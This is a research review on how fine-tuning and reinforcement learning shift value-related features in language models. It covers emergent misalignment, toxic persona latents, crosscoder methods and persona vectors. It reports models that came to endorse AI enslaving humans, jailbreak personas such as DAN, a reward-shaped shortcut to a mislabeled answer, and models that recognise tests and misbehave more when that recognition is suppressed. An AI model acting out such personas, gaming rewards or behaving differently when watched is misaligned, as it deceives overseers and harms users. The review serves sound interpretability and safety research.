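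The models were Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects. When Llama 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The training data leaned the same way, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

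Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training with standard data rarely changes these values. The preferred and rejected answers there usually differ in style rather than stance. But on climate change, one preference method raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

The researchers also created 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances to test the effect of a clear difference in values. When training favored support for immigration, DPO produced a drift of 0.53. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, produced almost none because it penalizes a model for departing from its starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed larger drifts.

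A similar pattern appears in much larger models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On several safety tests, the resulting models performed very similarly to the released models, which had gone through further stages, including reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that other model families may differ.

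Records like these can show when and by how much a model's answers changed, and which training data caused it. For anyone choosing checkpoints for a crosscoder, the early drift is a strong reason to save many from the first tenth of supervised fine-tuning. But several internal changes could produce the same record. Take the rise in neutral answers on immigration:

- A feature for declining to answer may have widened to include political questions, which would be migration.
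- The model may have started to rely more on an existing feature for balanced discussion, which would be reweighting.
- Training may have created a feature for contested topics.

Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers that resembled refusals. That makes the first possibility worth testing, but their data aren't enough to distinguish it from the others.

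The content of training examples can be a poor predictor of what a model will learn from them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often fails to remove the trait from the model. Pretraining may have already produced the relevant features, and the remaining examples may have been enough to activate them despite showing no visible trace of the trait.

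## What happens to value features when narrow fine-tuning makes a model misaligned?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the case they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave plainly illegal advice.

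The insecure code alone doesn't explain the misalignment, because the same code didn't produce it when the user in each training example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the assistant seems to have in the examples. If so, fine-tuning may have changed something general, such as a persona, and model diffing might be able to find that change.

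Any search through checkpoints needs a control, though. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on either secure or insecure code and tested it every 10 steps. The probability of misaligned choices changed quickly in both versions, which diverged only after about 40 steps. Comparing the start with step 20 would have shown a large change that had nothing to do with insecure code.

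### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the general change inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject made the model misaligned on 44 test questions, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted similarly.

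The researchers then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text, and kept it fixed from then on.
2. They ran the chat model and its fine-tuned versions on the test questions. For each latent, they subtracted its average activity before fine-tuning from its average activity afterwards.
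3. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
4. They steered the original chat model with each of the 1,000 and narrowed the list to the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The latent with the tenth-largest increase had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it fired most on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about shelling mansions. In chat logs, it fired on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without limits. It activated more strongly on a random jailbreak of that kind than on a random ordinary request 96% of the time. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

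Steering the original chat model by adding the latent's decoder direction made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Among the models compared, the increase in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with very little training. Starting from the model fine-tuned on insecure code, they trained on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. This left 0.1% of answers misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But after the health training, the toxic persona latent was still more active than in the original model, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The reversal can therefore be incomplete even when a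 model scores well on the test questions.

When the fine-tuning data mixed correct and incorrect examples, the toxic persona latent's activity rose clearly with only 5% incorrect data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent could therefore be a useful early warning, but it can also be active without misaligned behavior.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some latents. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activity fell most. The one with the largest drop responds to clear explanations in web text, and in conversations it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it in the misaligned models reduced misaligned answers to below 1%. Many of the latents that could restore alignment when strengthened had little effect when subtracted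 from the original model. Misalignment therefore seems to involve both a gain in harmful personas and a loss of the usual assistant persona, and a study that ranked only increases in latent activity would miss the loss.

### Rewarding bad answers

In Wang and colleagues' supervised experiments, the model learned to copy thousands of complete bad answers, which might have contained enough information to teach it a new persona. In their reinforcement learning experiments, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had much less to copy because it wrote its own answers and another model scored each one. The scorer rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or cars in one set of runs, and good answers in another.

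Rewarding bad answers caused significant misalignment in many of these subjects, but rewarding good answers did not. In the health run, training collapsed and the model never learned to earn high reward. A version of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the standard version, a difference that had not appeared in the supervised experiments.

The misaligned models also sometimes described a change of character in their written reasoning. One model referred to a "bad boy persona", and others mentioned "DAN", a well-known jailbreak character. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned a persona other than ChatGPT much more often than those rewarded for good advice.

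Wang and colleagues argue that a single score per answer contains so little information that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is plausible, but the evidence for o3-mini comes only from its answers and written reasoning. The SAE comparison covered GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that o3-mini relied on a similar latent.

### More use or a new meaning?

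After fine-tuning, the toxic persona latent is more active on the same questions. Strictly, this change in firing pattern would count as migration. But the latent may represent something about the model's own role, in which case it could fire on new inputs without changing its meaning. For example, a question about making quick money might now activate the latent because the model is about to answer as a villain.

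The best evidence for this reading is a test in which Wang and colleagues activated the toxic persona latent in the original chat model and measured the model's training loss on each dataset. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss falls as that probability rises. Activating the latent lowered the loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised it on nearly all the correct-advice ones. Training could therefore lower the loss on bad advice just by activating a direction that was already in the model.

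The quick re-alignment also suggests that the concept survived fine-tuning, since 35 steps would probably be too few to rebuild it. But neither result rules out a smaller change in the latent's meaning. For example, it might have come to respond to any confident advice as well as to villains.

Researchers could test whether the latent's meaning has widened by having both models read text whose wording makes clear who is speaking, such as villains' speeches and doctors' advice. If the meaning were the same, the latent would activate on the villains' speeches but not the doctors' advice in both models. If it had widened, the latent would also activate on the doctors' advice in the misaligned model. Wang and colleagues interpreted the latent from text that the base and chat models read, so their examples don't show what it responds to in the misaligned models.

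### Small changes and Delta-Crosscoder

Wang and colleagues could use a fixed SAE because brief fine-tuning leaves most of a model's representations unchanged. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders. Ordinary crosscoders can miss the changes from brief fine-tuning, because they favor latents that both models use, and these changes are often small, rare and confined to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026) aims to fix this.

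Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length 0.5 to one token in 100. A latent for this change would reduce the average squared error per token by 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025. A latent for a minor detail that both models share might reduce the squared error by 0.05 in each model on one token in ten, which averages to 0.01 per token. The latent for the shared detail would then reduce the error four times as much, even if the rare change is what makes the model dangerous.

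The new method adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations, Δ = *a*<sup>later</sup> − *a*<sup>early</sup>:

‖Δ − (*W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>later</sup> − *W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>early</sup>) *f*<sub>non-shared</sub>‖².

The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and exclude them from the new term. In the example, the rare change leaves an error of 0.25 in that term until a non-shared latent accounts for it. The shared detail is the same in both models, so it leaves no error in the term for a latent to reduce.

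They also make the rare changes more common in the training text. Each model answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models then process all 200,000 prompts with their answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain whatever fine-tuning taught it.

The team tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six were emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two had learned false beliefs from invented documents, one had learned to hint at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. A method succeeded if it produced a latent whose steering effects and most strongly activating examples matched the training. The table compares the team's method with a crosscoder that uses Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' shared-latent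 remedy, and with BatchTopK crosscoders that keep 200 or 400 latents active.

| Test models | Delta-Crosscoder | Shared-latent remedy | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen 2.5 7B (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misaligned Llama 3.1 8B (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False belief about a Kansas abortion vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False belief about baking cakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
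| Secret word "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's discussion gives the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents a total of four instead of five. Either way, the older crosscoders had some success with misalignment. They succeeded on all three Qwen models and failed on all three Llama models, which suggests that the newer method's advantage depends heavily on the model. It is also hard to say which part of the method produced this advantage, because the difference term has a weight of only 0.005 and the reported ablations vary the training data and dictionary size but do not remove that term.

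The crosscoder's scores were closer to those of a method without SAEs, the Activation Difference Lens, which gives an AI agent information from activation differences and lets it question both models. On a five-point scale for identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning, the two methods scored similarly on misalignment and false beliefs, both scored perfectly on the secret word, and the agent did better at identifying the liking for cats. The tests were not identical, because the crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples and steered answers, while the agent's scores were the best ones already published.

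The method repeatedly found two latents in the misaligned models. Strengthening one made the original model give harmful answers, and strengthening the other made it refuse even harmless requests. Suppressing the refusal latent made the models comply with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment in these models therefore seems to involve refusal as well as a harmful persona.

For tracking value features, the difference term has the same drawback as the difference SAE described earlier. A harm feature that only changed direction would create a large Δ, and the loss would push it into the non-shared latents. The method does pass a test on two identical copies of a Llama model, where every relative norm in the non-shared section was between 0.492 and 0.506, but identical copies have no differences. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on harmless text, in which features might move without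 changing their meaning.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also follow a trait without training a dictionary. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as an automatic way to turn a plain-language description of a trait into a direction. The vector *v* is the average activation for a group of responses that show the trait minus the average for a group that doesn't. To measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model towards the trait, a researcher can project the change in its average activation onto the vector:

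shift = (*ā*<sup>later</sup> − *ā*<sup>early</sup>) · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

In the toy layer, suppose the vector for an evil persona is (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning changes the average activation by (0.6, 0.8), the shift is 1. If the change is (0.8, −0.6), the shift is 0, although the activation has moved just as far. A shift of zero could therefore mean either that the trait is no more active than before or that the trait's direction has changed.

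According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting persona vectors, either while a model is running or during fine-tuning, can change how much emergent misalignment it shows. If models with larger shifts along these vectors also behaved worse, the shift would be useful for monitoring. But the correlation would not show that a vector still represented the same trait, because any direction the new behavior depends on could shift more as that behavior gets worse.

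Researchers can also use persona vectors to check the names they give to latents. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, *Delta-Crosscoder* labels its main latent "toxic persona". The latent's cosine similarity with a persona vector for toxicity was 0.171, about ten times the typical value for random directions in that model, so the two are clearly related. But only about 3% of the latent's squared length lies along the toxicity vector (0.171² ≈ 0.03), and the latent's cosine similarity with a persona vector for refusal was slightly higher, at 0.175. The label may fairly describe what the latent does when strengthened, but it describes the latent's direction poorly.

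### Are these models too easy?

Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually obvious changes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that activation differences on the first few tokens of random text were enough to reveal what a model had been fine-tuned on. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 passages, then translates the averages into words and uses them for steering. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

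The traces can reflect the subject of the training more than its moral character. In a Qwen model made misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the words closest to the difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments". A researcher looking for a change in values could easily find a change in topic instead. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over several subjects and by testing whether each latent caused misaligned answers.

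Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to whatever all the training examples have in common. When they removed the bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces but sometimes made the intended behavior harder to learn. They warn that these models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat tuning.

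The warning applies to the results above, since the ten models used to test the new crosscoder belong to the same four families. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively straightforward. They knew which behavior to look for, could measure it easily, and had good reason to expect it to be among the largest changes. Researchers would have none of these advantages in studying a shift in what a model classifies as harmful that was spread over months of mixed training.

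### An old concept or a new label?

Several researchers argue that fine-tuning activates persona features formed in pretraining. Alternatively, researchers may be finding a direction that changes during fine-tuning, seeing that it produces bad behavior, and naming it after a concept it may not have represented beforehand.

Steering the original model can't always show whether a capability existed before fine-tuning. The cake model in the *Delta-Crosscoder* tests had learned from invented documents that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F. The original model correctly rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the cake latent. It presumably had no such belief stored already, so steering strongly enough along a direction learned from the fine-tuned model can apparently produce new behavior in the original. The researchers say that their misalignment latent reveals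 a capability the original model already had, but the same kind of test would have supported that conclusion about the cake claim.

Wang and colleagues' evidence is stronger because their SAE learned its directions from the base model, before any fine-tuning on bad advice, but they used the misaligned models to choose which of the 2.1 million directions to study. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It describes this as the difference between "a pre-existing cause and a post-hoc descriptor". It also compares those directions with random ones, which helps rule out the possibility that any sufficiently large intervention would have the same effect.

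Results from other models fit this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found many stories about villains and domination. The features might have come from such stories, but the search doesn't show that the models learned them there.

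Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. One would expect this if fine-tuning built on existing features, but it is weaker evidence than the steering results, because almost any effect of brief training would depend partly on what the model already represented.

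There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning draws on features the model already had, but less evidence that those features amount to a single concept of wrongdoing. Strengthening GPT-4o's toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, even though most of the training data contained factual errors. Strengthening a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of misbehavior, and none matched the pattern produced by any single latent. The number of latents involved also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, enlarging the dictionary to about 114,000 latents turned the one or two main latents into about six related ones.

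Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep personas apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) contrasts this with a simple reweighting of the assistant persona. If personas blurred together, the toxic persona latent might still fire and cause harm, but its meaning would change because it would no longer distinguish a villain from other characters. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in character as the base model would. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, reweighting would be enough to explain the misalignment.

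## What does reinforcement learning change?

Most of the fine-tuning described so far trains the model to imitate finished answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead makes the model's own high-scoring answers more likely, so a feature can gain influence because it helps the model earn reward. In the models researchers have compared, RL seems to add few new features and mainly changes when the model uses the ones it has. That evidence comes mostly from mathematics and tool use. If RL changes when a feature like harm is active, the feature could now represent a different concept of harm.

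### What reward can strengthen

Suppose a harm feature with activity *f* affects refusal through a single weight *w*, and *b* stands for everything else that matters. The model refuses a request with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*wf* + *b*)</sup>).

Imitation increases log *p* for an example refusal. RL with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for answering increases the expected reward, which is *p* itself. The push on *w* is the slope in each case:

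imitation: (1 − *p*) *f*

reinforcement: *p* (1 − *p*) *f*

If the model refuses half the time, the imitation update is 0.5*f* and the RL update is 0.25*f*. If it refuses once in a thousand attempts, they are 0.999*f* and about 0.001*f*. Imitation pushes hardest towards behavior the model almost never produces, while RL has almost no effect on a behavior until it appears. We should therefore expect RL to build mostly on what the model already does some of the time.

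The formula also shows how reward can strengthen the wrong feature. If a feature for hostile tone has the same activity *f* in the rewarded conversations, its weight gets the same increase, and the model may later refuse an angry message about chess. Imitation has this problem too, but a written refusal can at least include the reason for refusing, which a single score can't.

Training also adjusts the earlier layers that compute *f*. Suppose the grader rewards refusing to write offensive jokes. Training could reach the same score either by making the model rely more on a separate feature for offense, which would be reweighting, or by making the harm feature fire on the jokes, which would be migration.

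The Claude Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, February 2026) describes a geometry problem whose correct answer, 24, was mislabeled as 48 in training. The model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Reward had apparently strengthened a shortcut to the labeled answer without removing the model's ability to find the right one, although the evidence is a single transcript.

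### Old reasoning steps, new timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's skill its base model already has. They trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 15 latents in the versions they used, on the reasoning model's activations averaged over each sentence. Each latent stood for a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained a steering vector to produce each kind of step in the base model, and combined the two models:

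1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the text continues with that token.
2. If they disagree, the SAE identifies which kind of step the reasoning model is taking.
3. The researchers steer the base model with the vector for that step, and the base model writes the token.

They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models this closed. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B.

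| Reasoning model | Training | Grade-school math | MATH500 | Other competition math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Across all sizes, the four RL models averaged about 76%. The reported average for the others is 11%, which seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four models trained purely by imitation average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. In two of the RL models, replacing the steering vectors with random directions lowered accuracy below the base model's, so the particular directions mattered.

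The conclusion needs some qualification. The 1.5-billion-parameter RL model may have been easier to reproduce partly because it had learned less. It scored 59% on MATH500, compared with 93% for the imitation-trained model of the same size, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that the two kinds of reasoning model perform similarly at comparable sizes. The combined system also uses the reasoning model at every token, and its steering vectors were optimized to predict that model's words. Even with this help, the system closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder tests for the two largest RL models. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for imitation could reflect the limits of their vectors.

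We also can't assume that this finding applies to value-relevant features. Like the toxic persona latent, a latent for checking a result may represent what the model itself is doing, so it can fire on new inputs without changing its meaning. A harm feature is supposed to respond to something in the text, so if RL made it fire on new inputs, its meaning might have changed.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on three distilled Qwen models and their base versions. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training them to imitate text written by its larger R1 model. R1 was trained with RL and the distilled models were not, so the comparison measures the effects of imitation, not of RL.

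Most latents were shared, and those specific to the distilled models included ones for self-correction and checking answers. Removing latents with larger decoder norms in the distilled model made words like "Wait" less likely there but hardly affected the base model. Choosing latents this way partly explains the contrast. Steering gives better evidence that individual latents matter, because strengthening one made the model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" again and again. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also uses crosscoders to study what leads a reasoning model to write "wait".

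### Checkpoints from a single run

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares RL with imitation directly by applying each to the same starting models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, with the same mathematics problems. The two methods had very different side effects. On a test of common sense, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 78% to 30% after imitation, but only to 76% after RL.

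Crosscoders pairing each trained model with its base showed a similar contrast, with many latents above a relative decoder norm of 0.8 after imitation and very few after RL. A further comparison with Llama 3.1 8B gave the same result. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look model-specific, so the difference between imitation and RL is more trustworthy than either count.

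Shi and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every fifth of an epoch (one pass through the training data), which makes theirs the closest published work to tracking features through an RL run. They paired each of five checkpoints with the base model, trained a separate crosscoder on each pair, and listed the 50 latents most specific to the checkpoint. Many latents stayed on the list throughout imitation training, but with RL, neighboring lists had almost nothing in common until late in training. The researchers interpret this as evidence that RL keeps reorganizing the feature space.

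A less interesting explanation is that so few latents stood out after RL that the top 50 may have included many with values only slightly above 0.5. Small random differences could then have determined which latents made the list. The researchers also point out that latents with the same number in different crosscoders need not correspond. The Pythia studies avoided this problem by training one crosscoder on many checkpoints at once, and the same approach would work for an RL run.

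For the finished models, Shi and colleagues did use one dictionary, a crosscoder trained on the base, imitation and RL models together. For each latent, they calculated each model's share of the total decoder norm. Norms of 1, 1 and 2, for example, give shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Again, far fewer latents belonged mainly to the RL model than to the imitation model. They describe RL as preserving and "reweighting" shared features, but "reweighting" here refers to decoder norms, which don't show how much later layers rely on a feature.

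They also looked for latents that help the RL model outside mathematics. They took five other tests, chose the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and identified latents that were more active in the RL model on all five tests. This gave 50 latents for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Switching these latents off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the chosen questions, and strengthening them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

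These figures probably exaggerate the latents' importance. The base model had failed every chosen question, so its score could not fall, and random guesses among four or five options would be right 20% to 25% of the time. Several of the gains are well above that, but the smallest are not. Applying the same intervention to random latents would provide a better baseline.

### A format that earns reward

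*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call external tools in a fixed format. It used dedicated feature crosscoders, which reserve some latents for each model. Strengthening one latent reserved for the RL model raised the share of its answers that named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. The largest gain with a standard crosscoder was 70 points, but it required 33 latents.

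The test had only 40 prompts, and this model was unusually easy to improve. Simply replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised its score from 19% to an average of 50% across the 48 trained crosscoders. The size of the steering effect therefore isn't good evidence that RL stored tool use in one feature.

The most distinctive RL latents detected the template of a tool call, not the general idea of using a tool. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, that model named a correct tool 7% of the time, up from zero, but never produced the required format. They suggest that the two models partly share the ability to choose a tool, while the format is specific to the RL model. If training on refusals worked the same way, the features that changed most might represent the standard form of a refusal, and a researcher could mistake them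 for a new concept of harm.

### Toxic vectors that stayed in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is the study of direct preference optimization (DPO) and toxic language mentioned earlier. DPO is a common substitute for RL, but it learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than from new answers the model writes during training.

The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model. They used it to find 128 vectors in the model's weights that make toxic words more likely. They then trained the model on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations until progress stopped, after about 6,000 pairs. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21.

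The toxic vectors barely changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The model's activations now triggered the vectors less often, and Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating these vectors.

Later work kept this account's claim that the toxic vectors survive DPO, but found that making them less active is only a small part of what DPO does. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the toxic neurons in several original models to their post-DPO activity and changed nothing else. This accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

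The fall in activity that Lee and colleagues measured may also be partly due to a change in the text. They averaged activity while each model wrote 20 tokens, and the model wrote different text after DPO. Suppose a toxic vector's average activity is 1.0 in the original model and 0.4 in the trained one, each reading its own text. If the average in the trained model is 0.9 on the original model's text, then most of the fall comes from the change in text, and the vector responds to the same text almost as it did before. The same problem can arise in any comparison that uses answers written by the models, and RL makes it worse because the answers keep changing throughout training.

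### How Anthropic compares its own snapshots

Developers can compare checkpoints that are not public. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) compares the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training. The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots about equally well. They then measured which latents' average activity had changed most on eight sets of prompts. Four sets contained scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. The other four covered the model's opinions, its tendency to flatter users, ordinary chat questions and pretraining documents.

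The card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar analysis across several checkpoints. The table gives the changes most relevant to values.

| Model | Prompts | More active after training | Less active after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Misconduct scenarios | Fake or suspicious content; machine-generated text; requests for harmful instructions | Mystical and often harmful AI personas; jailbreaks about misaligned AIs |
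| Sonnet 4.5 | Flattery tests | Factual explanation | None highlighted |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opinion questions | None highlighted | An AI reflecting on itself |
| Opus 4.6 | Honesty tests and training tasks | Uncertainty; misinformation; factual accuracy | None highlighted |
| Opus 4.6 | Flattery tests | Skepticism about supernatural claims | None highlighted |
| Opus 4.6 | Misconduct scenarios | None highlighted | AIs in science fiction; AIs explaining their nature |

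Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had become more likely to recognize artificial test scenarios. To see whether this affected behavior, the researchers suppressed 14 directions that seemed related to recognizing tests, including four latents from the comparison. In one set of misconduct scenarios, the unaltered model never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions led to misconduct in up to 9% of cases, while suppressing ten random latents by the same amount led to none. The effect was smaller in the research scenarios and absent in those about financial crime.

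Anthropic believes that recognizing a test explains only part of the model's good behavior. The earlier snapshot misbehaved more often under the same suppression, which suggests that the final model had also improved in other ways. The researchers found no growth in features for deception or secrecy, although they say their experiments were far from conclusive. They also see the decline of the harmful-persona latents as a sign of real improvement. This fits OpenAI's finding that a toxic persona latent becomes more active in misaligned models, but the card doesn't report a steering test of the latents that declined.

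It is less clear whether the "fake or suspicious content" latent changed its meaning. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the latent's activity only on the prompts, so both snapshots received the same text and the change must have come from the model. Activity hardly changed on pretraining documents, which is evidence against the latent responding to a broader range of text in general. Invented scenarios are fake, so the later model may have applied the same concept more accurately. But Anthropic had also trained the model on very similar scenarios, and the latent could have become partly a detector for that style of writing.

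The Opus 4.6 results are harder to interpret because Anthropic selected notable examples by hand and doesn't report steering tests for these latents. Anthropic suggests that training tasks for honesty increased the model's attention to factual accuracy, and that tasks against flattery made it more skeptical. That is plausible, but at least the flattery results came from whole transcripts, so the skepticism latent might have become more active only because the model was writing more skeptical answers. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many kinds of test, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

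Later cards continue this work. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic monitors activations on RL transcripts and examines how post-training affects transgressive actions. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

### Why value features are hard to follow through a run

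Anthropic's comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of RL from those of imitation. Shi and colleagues followed a single RL run, but it rewarded correct mathematics. No public study yet seems to track features for harm, honesty or refusal across the checkpoints of one RL run.

The most basic obstacle is that developers usually release only the finished weights, so outside researchers have to run the RL themselves, on models small enough to afford. They also need a suitable reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a grader for harm has errors and biases, so a feature that tracks the grader's scores may stop tracking harm itself.

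The choice of text also matters, because a crosscoder needs every checkpoint to read the same passages. If the passages all come from the early model, they may contain little of what RL later taught, and if they all come from the final model, the early checkpoints will be reading text they would rarely write. Researchers could extend the approach in *Delta-Crosscoder* and have every checkpoint read every checkpoint's answers, which would also separate changes in the model from changes in its writing. But the amount of processing grows quickly with the number of checkpoints. If ten checkpoints each wrote 100,000 answers, each would have to read all one million, for a total of ten million readings.

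Finally, the run has to change the model's values enough to measure. PPO, the RL method in *Value Drifts*, hardly changed them. OpenAI's experiment with o3-mini is more promising because rewarding bad advice made that model misaligned. If OpenAI kept the intermediate checkpoints, a fixed SAE could show whether a persona latent became more active before the misaligned answers appeared.

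## Does a matched feature still refer to the same thing?

Suppose a harm feature passes every test described so far. It fires on the same inputs at an early and a late checkpoint, it affects refusals in the same way at both, and the match recurs when researchers retrain the dictionaries. These results don't establish that the feature still refers to harm if, as many philosophers think, what a representation refers to depends partly on facts outside the system that has it.

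### From activations to reference

The argument has four steps:

1. To match features, a researcher uses only what the models do on a set of inputs. This means their activations, and sometimes their outputs after an intervention.
2. If the models do the same things in two different situations, the researcher gets the same match in both.
3. A feature's referent depends partly on something else, such as its causal history or the model's environment.
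4. The researcher can therefore get the same match whether or not the referent has changed.

Researchers match features using records that depend only on the model's weights and the test inputs. What a feature refers to may also depend on the model's causal history and environment. If a change in either can change the referent while the weights stay fixed, no way of matching features from those records will detect it.

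The first step accurately describes crosscoders, probes and removal tests. Running the models on more text would not help, because two models with the same weights have the same activations on every text. But researchers often know facts that the matching doesn't use, such as which data the developers trained on between two checkpoints, and they can consider these separately. The second step is only the claim that the same calculation on the same numbers gives the same result. Most of the dispute is about the third step.

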